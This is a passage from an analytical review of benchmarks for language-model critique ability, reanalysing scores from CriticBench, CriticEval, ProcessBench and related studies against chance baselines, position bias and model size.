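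### The threshold within each domain

A single score also hides large differences between the five domains. Their shares of wrong responses vary widely, so each has a different coin-flip baseline. The table gives few-shot scores for the pretrained LLaMA-2 models and for Vicuna, from smallest to largest.

| Domain | Share wrong | Coin flip | LLaMA-2: 7B, 13B, 70B | Vicuna: 7B, 13B, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
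| Mathematics | 66.5% | 57.08 | 31.57, 28.27, 49.67 | 30.93, 44.39, 51.97 |
| Commonsense | 44.0% | 46.82 | 56.99, 48.42, 57.03 | 54.64, 51.05, 47.39 |
| Symbolic | 34.5% | 40.84 | 45.12, 24.83, 56.77 | 48.75, 55.66, 53.17 |
| Code | 62.9% | 55.73 | 7.74, 19.82, 53.72 | 29.83, 39.59, 65.23 |
| Algorithmic | 34.0% | 40.51 | 30.97, 5.83, 16.98 | 2.04, 7.55, 7.77 |

If critique ability appeared above 13 billion parameters, we would expect each family to stay below the baseline up to that size and then cross it. Of the ten series in the table, only Vicuna on code does this. On commonsense questions, the smallest models in both families beat the baseline, and Vicuna gets worse as it grows. In mathematics, neither family reaches the baseline at any size.

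Even the failures on algorithmic tasks don't show that the models couldn't tell right responses from wrong ones. This domain has 282 responses, of which 96 are wrong, so we can work out the whole-number counts behind a pooled score. LLaMA-2-70B's score of 16.98, less than half the baseline, fits a critic that flagged ten responses and was right about nine of them. The only other combination that fits is 18 correct flags out of 116, which would be far worse than guessing. A guesser would get nine or more right out of ten less than once in 2,000 tries, so the model could apparently spot a few errors very reliably but let nearly all the others pass. Vicuna-7B's score of 2.04 fits just two flags, one of them right, which is too few to judge its ability.

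Lin and colleagues also report that critics did better on responses from weak models than on those from strong ones, and suggest that weak models make more obvious mistakes. Differences in error rates would produce some of this pattern in F1 scores even if the mistakes were equally obvious. LLaMA-2-7B solved 32% of the questions and GPT-4 solved 74%. If their judged responses were right about that often, a coin flip would have an F1 score of 58 on LLaMA-2-7B's responses and 34 on GPT-4's. Lin and colleagues' explanation may still be correct, because Zhou and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-72B, which covered only wrong answers, show the same pattern.

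More recent results suggest that 13 billion parameters is no longer a useful dividing line, at least on some tasks. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) tested whether critics could detect answers that misread a value in a table. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters and no special training for the task, had an F1 score of 69.51 on 3,600 balanced samples. Flagging every answer would score 66.7, so this is one of the few small-model scores better than guessing, though only by about three points. The judged responses in CriticBench (Lin) are still in use. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) combined them with data from CriticEval to test newly trained critics.

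### The prompt alone can move a model across the baseline

Changing the prompt often had a larger effect than changing the size of the model.

| Critic | Verdict only | Analysis, then verdict | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B chat | 60.47 | 46.81 | 42.31 |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 58.41 | 42.87 | 47.79 |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.45 | 11.80 | 40.56 |
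| Vicuna-13B | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 |
| Vicuna-33B | 23.96 | 45.64 | 51.83 |
| Mixtral-8×7B instruct | 33.36 | 43.34 | 53.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |

LLaMA-2-7B chat scores ten points above the baseline with the verdict-only prompt and below it with the other two. If Lin and colleagues had based their claim on the verdict-only prompt, they would have found critique ability in this model, the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model, but not in Vicuna-33B or Mixtral. GPT-4 is the only critic in the table that scores higher with all three prompts than it would by flagging everything.

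Lin and colleagues think the models are inconsistent because they had little training in critique and struggle without clear examples. The few-shot prompt, which they call the better choice in every case, gave the highest scores for Vicuna, Mixtral and GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 and all three LLaMA-2 chat models scored higher when they gave only a verdict. Those higher scores may not reflect better critiques, since a prompt that made a model reject more responses would also raise its F1.

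The wording of the prompts makes this a real possibility. The two prompts without examples tell the critic to review its own previous answer and "find problems" with it, although most of the responses came from other models. The few-shot prompt asks whether the answer is correct and asks for problems only if it is wrong. It therefore changes the instruction as well as adding examples, so a model that follows instructions literally might reject more answers under the first wording. Vicuna-13B did not, since it accepted most responses under both of the prompts without examples.

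The middle prompt also requires the analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured data format, which may have made some of the smaller models' verdicts unreadable.

### Solving and critiquing rise together

Lin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions themselves. Models that solved more questions tended to be better critics, and the relation was roughly linear. With the few-shot critique prompt, the correlation between the published solving and critique scores is about 0.80. On average, a model that solved one percentage point more of the questions scored about 0.9 points higher as a critic. GPT-4 strengthens the correlation because it is far ahead on both measures, and without it the correlation is 0.67.

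If critique ability follows problem-solving ability this closely, critique would jump suddenly only if problem-solving did too or if the scoring rule created the jump. The scores show no sudden jump in problem-solving. From smallest to largest, the pretrained LLaMA-2 models solved 32%, 39% and 56% of the questions, while their critique scores fell and then rose.

Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, is the clearest exception. It solved 45% of the questions, more than Vicuna-33B, but had the lowest few-shot critique score, 25.78. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.88. Phi-2's developers trained it on selected web pages, textbooks and synthetic exercises, with a focus on reasoning, language understanding and knowledge. Lin and colleagues suggest that this training taught it to solve problems but not to assess solutions.

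Phi-2's low score may also just reflect a tendency to accept answers. Unless it did worse than random guessing, it flagged at most 17% of the responses as wrong. On algorithmic tasks, its score is consistent with flagging five of 282 responses, three of them correctly. The training data may explain this tendency, but the score alone can't show that Phi-2 was unable to recognise mistakes.

The relation between solving and critiquing also varied by type of task. Critique scores were higher than solving scores in mathematics and code, and lower on algorithmic tasks. Lin and colleagues concluded that models critique better when a task depends on logic than when it depends on detail. However, the two scores have different chance baselines. In mathematics, a coin flip earns a critique score of 57 but would solve very few problems. The average critique score was below the coin-flip baseline in mathematics,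 code and algorithmic tasks, and above it in commonsense and symbolic reasoning.

Later studies with better measures support some of these findings. Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the mean of a critic's accuracy on right and wrong answers. A critic that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure, however often it flags answers as wrong. The link between solving and critiquing does not depend on F1, because Zhou and colleagues still found a strong linear relation when they averaged over all problems, though it was weaker for reasoning in natural language.

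There is also better evidence that mathematics and logic suit critics. Lu and colleagues measured how much a critic could raise a model's accuracy by filtering its answers:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Guessing produces a gain of zero on any task, so a gain can't come from the answers being easy or hard to judge. Gains were largest for mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT, and smaller for tasks that depended on factual knowledge. This makes sense because checking a completed Sudoku is much quicker than solving one, but someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

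Models can be better at checking than at solving, even on very hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged individual steps of their own solutions, which human experts had marked as correct or incorrect. The share of verdicts that agreed with the experts was higher than the share of steps that were correct. The comparison is meaningful because a critic that accepted every step would only equal the solving score.

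Larger models and better training data could improve both solving and critiquing, so a correlation between the two does not show that one causes the other. Training experiments test the link more directly. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B to critique and correct solutions, and it went from solving 50.4% of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt to solving 57.6%. However, the corrections in the training data were partial solutions. A version trained only on critiques reached 52.8%, a gain of 12 problems out of 500. Learning to critique may have helped, but most of the improvement seems to have required practice at writing solutions.

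## Critique quality graded by people and by GPT-4

Graders can rate the text of a critique rather than only its verdict, which allows partial credit. Studies that do this mostly find that critiques improve gradually with model size. In the broadest of these studies, however, the same models' scores rise far more steeply when they only have to choose the better of two responses.

### Human ratings of critiques

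Saunders and colleagues collected human ratings of critiques in 2022. They fine-tuned five models to summarise what a text says about a chosen topic and to critique such summaries. For example, one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, as is clear from the king's name, Minecraft Steve. Raters marked each critique as helpful or not, and a model's score was the share of its critiques marked helpful.

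Each model had to critique its own summaries, so the test became harder as the models improved. The share of summaries in which raters found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Larger models still wrote helpful self-critiques more often, even when Saunders and colleagues counted only summaries in which raters had found a flaw themselves. The researchers also had the models critique one another's summaries. Larger models were better critics and their summaries were harder to criticise, but the first effect was stronger. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones.

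These curves can't show whether the ability appears at a certain number of parameters, because Saunders and colleagues plotted them against prediction error. The training data also contained more critiques of summaries by larger models than by smaller ones, though the researchers thought this mattered little. On four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order, a program checked the critiques. The trends were similar but less clear. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that critiques must improve with scale, but they believed that models had only recently become large enough to critique realistic work.

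A second test, in which each model revised its own summary, best supports that belief. Only the larger models improved their summaries. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the research, said small models could not improve their output with their own critiques.

The scoring contributed to this apparent threshold. A model could keep its original summary if it predicted that the revision would attract more criticism, and a model that always did so would tie with itself, however badly it revised. When the researchers removed this option, small models did exceptionally badly at revising in response to a critique. The option had therefore kept their bad revisions from lowering the flat part of the first curve.

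The revisions are also weak evidence that the critiques helped. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it predicted would be most helpful. Letting the model make several revisions without a critique and pick the best may have worked even better. In a commentary also called *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former member of the team wrote that the best critique-based revisions beat the original summaries about 60% of the time, and found this suggestive but too small to be decisive.

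Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the models' critiques mentioned all the flaws the models could detect. They chose the better of two summaries using either the model's estimate of the probability that each was flawed or people's ratings of how serious the flaw in the model's written critique was. The model's estimates worked better by about the same margin at every scale, so the critiques seem to have left out some of what the models could detect. On addition and reading comprehension, the written critiques worked better. McAleese and colleagues found something similar with code. They trained a classifier to recognise programs with planted bugs, and in the 10% of cases where it was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The grade for a written critique is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a model can detect.

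McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare four critiques of the same code and rate each from 1 to 7. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which the difference between two ratings gives the probability of winning:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Ratings of critique quality have no floor, so two very weak critics can still get different scores. The critics tested came from the GPT-4 family and were pretrained with widely varying amounts of computation. At every scale, contractors preferred critiques from a model trained on ratings of critiques to those from ChatGPT with only a prompt. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to miss as few planted bugs as the trained critic.

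Human grades are noisy too. In Saunders and colleagues' study, two raters agreed on which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a known bug, but often disagreed about which critique was better overall. Random disagreement pushes win rates towards 50%, which makes real differences between models look smaller.

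### How CriticEval grades a critique

Lan and colleagues reduced the need for human graders by using GPT-4. They first released their benchmark, CriticEval, as *CriticBench*, a name that three different benchmarks have had. CriticEval has nine tasks: translation, chat, question answering, summarisation, avoiding harmful replies, two forms of mathematics, and coding with and without the results of running the program. Each task has around 100 questions or other inputs. For mathematics and code, they kept only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters had got wrong.

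The benchmark tests four skills. In feedback, a model critiques one response. In comparison, it decides which of two responses is better and explains why. In correction, it revises a response, usually with the help of a human-checked critique, so this task measures rewriting more than critique. In meta-feedback, it grades another model's critique.

Several models generated the responses to be judged, GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 7, and people checked the ratings. Lan and colleagues then picked a low-, a medium- and a high-quality response for each input and added correct responses for every task except coding with execution results. Annotators classed 75% of the errors in the low-quality responses as obvious, compared with 20% in the high-quality ones.

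To grade a critique, GPT-4 reads it alongside the question, the response and a reference critique. It explains its assessment and gives a grade from 1 to 10. The reference counts as an 8, and a better critique can score higher. GPT-4 also drafted the references, which annotators checked and revised.

In one example, a user asked for some cool music from the 1920s and the response suggested "In the Mood", which Glenn Miller recorded in 1939. The critique by Qwen-72B, a model from Alibaba, read well and asked for more background and more examples, but missed the wrong date. GPT-4 gave the critique a 2 because the reference mentioned the error. In another example, a user asked for a Danish dessert and the response listed onion, cabbage and other unsuitable ingredients, some more than once. The critique was one sentence noting that the recipe was missing. GPT-4 gave it an 8 without the reference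 and a 2 with it.

Lan and colleagues checked GPT-4's grades against human grades using a rank correlation, which is 1 if GPT-4 and the human graders put the critiques in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| What GPT-4 graded | Correlation with people | Average for human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, test set | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Feedback, development set | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comparisons | 0.70 | 0.77 |
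| Corrections | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The figure for feedback on the development set (a second sample of the same tasks) fell from 0.66 to 0.47 without the references. GPT-4 agreed with people least on feedback, the skill closest to critique in the ordinary sense. This level of agreement is probably good enough to compare averages over hundreds of critiques, because random errors mostly cancel out, but averaging would not remove a consistent preference for one style of critique.

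### Gradual growth in the grades

Lan and colleagues tested 35 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives test-set results for four families of chat models. The overall grade is the average of the scores for feedback, comparison and correction. The last column gives the share of pairs for which the model chose the better response whichever response came first.

| Model | Overall grade | Feedback | Comparison | Right choice in both orders |
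|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 4.63 | 4.05 | 3.47 | 5.33% |
| Qwen, 14B | 5.35 | 4.81 | 3.98 | 15.78% |
| Qwen, 72B | 6.01 | 5.57 | 5.02 | 44.00% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 4.22 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 5.33% |
| Llama-2, 13B | 4.71 | 3.70 | 3.32 | 22.67% |
| Llama-2, 70B | 5.06 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 21.11% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 5.66 | 5.20 | 4.62 | 23.78% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 6.20 | 6.03 | 5.10 | 44.67% |
| Mistral, 7B | 5.39 | 4.70 | 4.28 | 27.88% |
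| Mixtral, 8×7B | 5.75 | 5.31 | 4.62 | 43.78% |

The overall grades rise with size in every family, without a sudden jump. In the two families with three sizes, the second increase in size added less than the first. Qwen gained 0.72 points when it doubled from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 0.66 when it then grew fivefold. Llama-2 gained 0.49 and then 0.35. Family mattered at least as much as size, since InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters beat Llama-2 with 70 billion.

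Lan and colleagues concluded that critique ability improves steadily with the number of parameters. The development set supports this for Qwen, whose scores rose with model size from 4.60 to 5.22 to 5.78, but Llama-2's rose from 3.35 to 4.14 and then fell to 3.66. The feedback grade of the largest Llama-2 model was 4.12 on the test set and 2.70 on the development set. That difference is twice the test-set gap between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, so Llama-2's steady rise on the test set is not reliable.

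Grades also have no obvious chance level. A stock critique that praised everything would score badly on poor responses but fairly well on correct ones, where there is little to criticize. Grades can therefore depend on how readily a critic approves, as verdict scores do. The feedback grades for responses of different quality suggest that this happened with Qwen.

| Critic | Low quality | Medium | High | Correct |
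|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 3.59 | 3.83 | 4.24 | 4.96 |
| Qwen, 14B | 4.85 | 4.40 | 4.56 | 5.84 |
| Qwen, 72B | 6.29 | 5.28 | 5.01 | 5.92 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.39 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.07 |

The smallest Qwen model scored highest on correct responses, as a critic that tends to approve would. GPT-4-turbo scored lowest on correct responses, perhaps because it found faults that were not there. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the grade rose by 2.70 points on low-quality responses but only 0.96 on correct ones. An average over all four levels of response quality therefore understates the improvement in finding flaws. Llama-2 does not show this pattern. Its smallest model scored 3.26 on low-quality responses and 3.49 on correct ones.

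### Choosing the better response in both orders

The scores for choosing between two responses look very different. Language models often favour a response because of its position in the pair, so Lan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a success only if the model chose the better response both times.

Suppose a model ignores quality and chooses the first response with probability *f*, independently each time. It is right with probability *f* when the better response comes first and 1 − *f* when it comes second, so:

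expected score = *f*(1 − *f*)

A model that flips a coin (*f* = 0.5) scores 25%, and one that always chooses the same position scores 0. The smallest Qwen and Llama-2 models scored 5.33%, far below the coin-flip score. The percentages fit whole numbers out of 450 pairs, so 5.33% is 24 pairs. A model that guessed one position 94% of the time would be expected to get the same score.

Strong position bias is the most likely explanation, but refusing to choose could also produce a score this low. Lan and colleagues' sample prompt lets the model answer that neither response is significantly better, and that answer never counts as a success. A model that gave this answer 54% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would also score about 5%.

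Llama-2's scores rise sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that the larger models are better at judging quality. The two larger models scored 22.67% and 21.11%, no better than they would have by flipping a coin for each presentation. The scores may have risen only because the smallest model has a stronger position bias.

A loss of position bias could even account for Qwen's whole rise, with no change in discrimination. An unbiased critic that chooses the better response 66% of the time would be right in both orders about 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), which matches Qwen-72B. If the same critic were so biased that it chose its favoured position 97% of the time, its score would fall to about 5% by the simple signal-detection formula. With a bias of 90%, it would score about 16%, close to Qwen-14B. These figures treat the two presentations as independent, and they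 show only that this explanation is possible.

The 25% baseline is too low for a critic that guesses consistently. A critic that always prefers the longer response, on pairs where length is unrelated to quality, would pick the same response in either order, so it would be right in both orders half the time. Of the scores given here, only GPT-4-turbo's 57.33% is above 50%. Distinguishing consistent guessing from real judgement would also require knowing how often each model was wrong in both orders.

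Comparing scores on easy and hard pairs helps show whether a critic was responding to quality. Easy pairs matched a low-quality response with a high-quality one, and hard pairs matched a medium-quality response with a high-quality one. A critic that ignored quality should do equally well on both. Qwen-72B scored 54% on easy pairs and 37% on hard ones, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance, so it was responding to quality. Qwen-14B scored 17% and 15%, which gives no sign that it could tell better responses from worse ones, although its bias may have hidden some ability to do so. Llama-2-13B scored 29% and 18%, and Llama-2-70B scored 23% and 20%, so the larger Llama model was not clearly better at judging quality.

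How abrupt Qwen's curve looks also depends on the horizontal axis. With the three models spaced evenly, the score rises by 10 points and then by 28, which looks abrupt. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of size covers the same distance, the score rises by about 10 points per doubling and then about 12, so the line is nearly straight. The score grows eightfold from near zero, but three models are too few to establish a threshold.

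The same Qwen models' overall grades rise gently with scale, while their rate of right choices rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that strict scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, and the choice test is strict because it requires two right answers. But the tasks also differ, since overall grades include feedback and correction while the choices involve only comparison. The comparison grades are a closer match, and for Qwen they rise from 3.47 to 3.98 to 5.02, still far more gently than the choices. Even these grades are for a written analysis, whereas the sample prompt for choosing has the model give its decision directly. A clean test of the scoring rule would apply both kinds of score to the same outputs.

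Lan and colleagues also used a measure that avoids both GPT-4's grading and the problem of presentation order. Models rated single responses, and the researchers correlated these ratings with human ones. Qwen's three models scored −0.08, 0.14 and 0.43, and Llama-2's scored 0.21, 0.31 and 0.33. Qwen again started lowest and improved steeply with size, so strict scoring of pairs can't fully explain its rise. But Mistral-7B scored 0.44, so a model with 7 billion parameters can do as well as Qwen-72B on this measure.

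### What an average grade can hide

The averages hide much weaker results in mathematics and code. Across all the models, feedback averaged 4.92 on the five language tasks and 3.19 on the four mathematics and code tasks. Llama-2-70B's feedback grade of 4.12 combines 5.63 on the language tasks with 2.24 on the others. Including corrections raises the overall grade further, because GPT-4 graded them only on the language tasks. The Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 7.11 for correction.

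Lan and colleagues checked whether corrected mathematics solutions reached the right answer and whether corrected code passed tests. The table shows the share of corrections that succeeded when the model had no critique, its own critique or a human-checked one.

| Model | No critique | Own critique | Human-checked critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 6.67% | 1.33% | 32.33% |
| Qwen, 14B | 8.33% | 6.67% | 38.00% |
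| Qwen, 72B | 14.83% | 7.83% | 54.67% |
| Llama-2, 7B | 5.50% | 2.83% | 21.00% |
| Llama-2, 13B | 5.17% | 4.50% | 24.67% |
| Llama-2, 70B | 8.50% | 5.33% | 42.34% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60.67% | 52.17% | 69.67% |

No model in these two families did better with its own critique than with none, although overall grades rose with model size. GPT-4-turbo's own critiques didn't help it either. These results suggest that a higher average grade doesn't make a larger Qwen model useful for checking its own mathematics.

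Critique grades can rise smoothly without usefulness rising smoothly, because an extra point in grade does not always bring the same gain in usefulness. When InternLM2-20B corrected mathematics and code, it succeeded 5.67% of the time without a critique, 7.15% with critiques by Llama-2-70B (average grade 2.24), 10.33% with its own critiques, and 50.50% with the human-checked reference critiques (grade 8). Lan and colleagues list the grade of InternLM2's own critiques as 7.53, but that is GPT-4-turbo's grade on these tasks, and InternLM2's other published averages imply about 5.0. If 5.0 is right, the first gain of almost three points in grade added about three percentage points to the success rate, and the next three points added 40. Some of the larger gain may come from GPT-4 having the right answers when it drafted the references.

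GPT-4 may also reward qualities other than finding the flaw. Language models often give longer text higher grades, so Lan and colleagues plotted each model's average grade against the average number of different tokens in its critiques. They found almost no relationship and attributed this to the concise references. This makes a strong bias toward length unlikely, but the plot compares averages for whole models. If weaker models wrote longer critiques, their lower quality could offset a bonus for length. The plot also doesn't show whether GPT-4 rewards fluency, confidence or resemblance to its own writing.

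GPT-4 drafted the references, and annotators revised only about 25% of its drafts for feedback, 35% for comparisons and 48% for corrections. A critic that writes like GPT-4 might therefore gain an advantage. UltraCM, a version of Llama-2-13B trained on critiques by GPT-4, had a higher feedback grade than the ordinary chat version (4.12 against 3.70), but its numerical ratings of responses agreed less with human ratings (0.22 against 0.31). It may have learned GPT-4's style without becoming a better judge of quality, or the training may have helped it write critiques but not give ratings. Auto-J, another 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's critiques, improved on both measures.

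GPT-4 can also misread a critique when it has a reference. In one case, a critic compared two Chinese translations of a sentence about a suite for clarinet, violin and piano. The first translation changed the clarinet to a flute, while the second changed it to a trombone and the suite to a quartet. The critic rightly preferred the first translation but accepted "flute" as correct. GPT-4 noticed this mistake and gave the critique a 4, whereas scoring only the choice would have given it full credit. But GPT-4 also said the critique had not addressed the quartet error, even though the critic had quoted the phrase containing that error and called the phrase incorrect.

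## Locating errors in mathematics, code and expert answers

Some benchmarks require the critic to locate the first error in an answer. Guessing rarely succeeds on these tests, because a critic that rejects a flawed eight-step solution at random has only about a one-in-eight chance of also naming the right step. Larger models usually score higher. On the best-known benchmark, however, much of the gain comes from larger critics accepting correct solutions that smaller critics reject, and less comes from finding more errors.

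Researchers had built tests of this kind by 2023. For MR-GSM8K, people marked each step of models' answers to GSM8K questions. BIG-Bench Mistake requires the critic to give the number of the incorrect step. Its prompt, as given in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, also tells the critic not to solve the problem, presumably to stop it from only comparing final answers. These sets are now mostly outdated. *Hard2Verify* classes the problems in MR-GSM8K as easy and the models that wrote its solutions as weak.

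### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave critics 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. The problems come from GSM8K and three harder tests: MATH, which has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which reach olympiad level. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. The researchers worked at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and are not the group behind *Critic-CoT*.

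One problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step, numbered 2 because the count starts at zero, then states that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), when it actually equals −cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, caught the mistake by testing the identity at 30°, where it fails.

Only the first error counts, because later steps may follow correctly from a false premise and people would disagree about how to mark them. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled the errors and could consult the official solutions. Three of them assessed each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators did not agree. The first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the flawed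 Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to locate, and critics may do worse on unfiltered work.

A critic that only re-solves the problem gains much less here than in CriticBench (Luo). A mismatch between its answer and the solution's shows that something is wrong, but not which step. If the answers match, the critic may miss the error. Only 7 of the 207 flawed solutions on GSM8K reach the right final answer, but 259 of 759 do on Omni-MATH.

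The score is an F1 built from two accuracies. Let *L* be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic locates the first error, and *S* the share of sound solutions that it accepts:

F1 = 2*LS* ÷ (*L* + *S*)

As with the similar F1 for verdicts, a critic that accepts every solution or flags every solution scores zero. If a critic flags solutions at random at a rate *f* and picks one of *n* steps at random, then *L* is *f* ÷ *n* and *S* is 1 − *f*. Average solution lengths in the benchmark range from roughly five to nine steps. A critic that guesses this way and flags half of the solutions gets an F1 of about 17 on five-step solutions and 10 on nine-step solutions. The highest F1 it can get at any flag rate is 19 for five steps and 12.5 for nine.

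### Scores by size and difficulty

The table shows F1 scores for every model family that Zheng and colleagues tested in more than one size. All the models date from 2024. Each critic assessed every solution eight times, and the scores use its most common answer.

| Family | Size | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
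| | 14B | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| | 32B | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| | 72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | 14.3 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| | 14B | 50.1 | 39.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| | 32B | 68.9 | 60.1 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| | 72B | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2 | 7B | 8.4 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
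| | 72B | 67.6 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 13.1 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| | 70B | 52.2 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| | 70B | 74.9 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 52.7 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that error identification improves with size within a model family. In every family, the largest model beats the smallest at all four levels of difficulty, and several of the smallest models score no better than random guessing. At first glance, this resembles the pattern Luo and colleagues reported, in which small models score near chance and large ones score well above it.

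Scores in the Qwen2.5 family, which has the most sizes, climb steeply from 7 to 14 billion parameters, dip at 32 billion and rise again at 72 billion, so they show neither smooth improvement nor a single jump. The dip appears at every level of difficulty. It also appears when each critic answers only once and always chooses the most likely next word (greedy decoding), so it probably reflects a real difference between the 14 and 32 billion parameter models.

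Problem difficulty changes the size of the gains between model sizes more than their order. Between 7 and 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 gains 33 points on the school problems in GSM8K but only 14 on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, so testing only school problems would make the improvement look more abrupt. The Llama families can't show whether improvement is gradual or sudden because each has only two sizes, and two points are consistent with either.

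### What lies behind the jump in F1

The two accuracies behind each F1 score show a different pattern from the score. The next table gives their averages over the four levels, with the sizes in the same order as before.

| Family | Sizes | Errors located (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 31, 38, 34, 46 | 35, 84, 96, 93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B, 14B, 32B | 4, 24, 41 | 99, 94, 91 |
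| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B, 72B | 11, 31 | 94, 96 |
| Qwen2 | 7B, 72B | 28, 40 | 10, 66 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 31, 18 | 7, 93 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 38, 41 | 3, 74 |

In the most striking case, Llama 3.1, the F1 score rises from 5.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 52.7 for the larger one, but the share of errors located hardly changes. On MATH the small model located more of them (42% against 35%). The score rose mainly because the large model accepted 74% of the sound solutions, while the small one accepted almost none. If the small model had accepted sound solutions as often as the large one and still located errors at its own rate, it would have scored about 50. Its actual score would probably be lower, because a model that flagged fewer solutions would probably also locate fewer errors.

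The larger Llama 3 model located fewer errors than the smaller one but still scored far higher because it raised so few false alarms. Similarly, most of Qwen2.5's large improvement between 7 and 14 billion parameters comes from accepting correct solutions more often. If the 7-billion-parameter model had accepted correct solutions as often as the 14-billion-parameter model, while locating errors at its own rate, it would have scored about 45 instead of 33.

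A critic that flags nearly everything will sometimes name the right step by luck. Llama-3.1-8B located 38% of the errors, and choosing steps at random would have located about 14%. The appropriate baseline is somewhat higher than 14%, because errors cluster in the early steps and a critic that always named a common position would beat a random choice. On GSM8K and MATH, where a large share of the errors fall in the first four steps, such a critic might be right about a quarter of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right more than 40% of the time on both. So it probably had some ability to locate errors but very little ability to recognize error-free solutions.

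Qwen2.5-Coder fits the emergence hypothesis better. Its models all accepted over 90% of sound solutions, so false alarms can't explain the rise from 4% to 24% to 41% of errors located. The gain was about 20 points for the first doubling in size and 14 per doubling after that, which is steep but not sudden. Part of the rise could still come from a growing willingness to flag solutions rather than a better ability to locate errors. The published accuracies can't separate the two, because they combine cases where the critic flagged a flawed solution but named the wrong step with cases where it missed the error completely.

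Scores also depend on whether the critic gives one answer or votes over several. With a single greedy answer, Llama-3.1-8B's average rises from 5.1 to 14.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model's falls to 44.2, so the tenfold gap becomes a threefold one. With one answer, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B located none of the 207 errors on GSM8K and accepted only 20% of the sound solutions, but with eight answers it accepted every sound solution. The most likely explanation is that many single answers contained no usable step number and voting made up for them. If so, this model's low score is partly due to badly formatted answers.

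### Small models since 2025

Critics now score above the floor at smaller model sizes than before. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ProcessBench on the 2025 Qwen3 family, using greedy decoding and leaving the models' extended reasoning mode off. The figures below for the two smallest models come from the benchmark's standard prompt, and the last two rows show older models tested for reference.

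| Critic | Average F1 | Errors located: GSM8K | Errors located: Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 20.9 | 17.9% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 65.9 | 54.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 71.6 | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 59.7 | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 58.6 | 68.6% | 29.0% |

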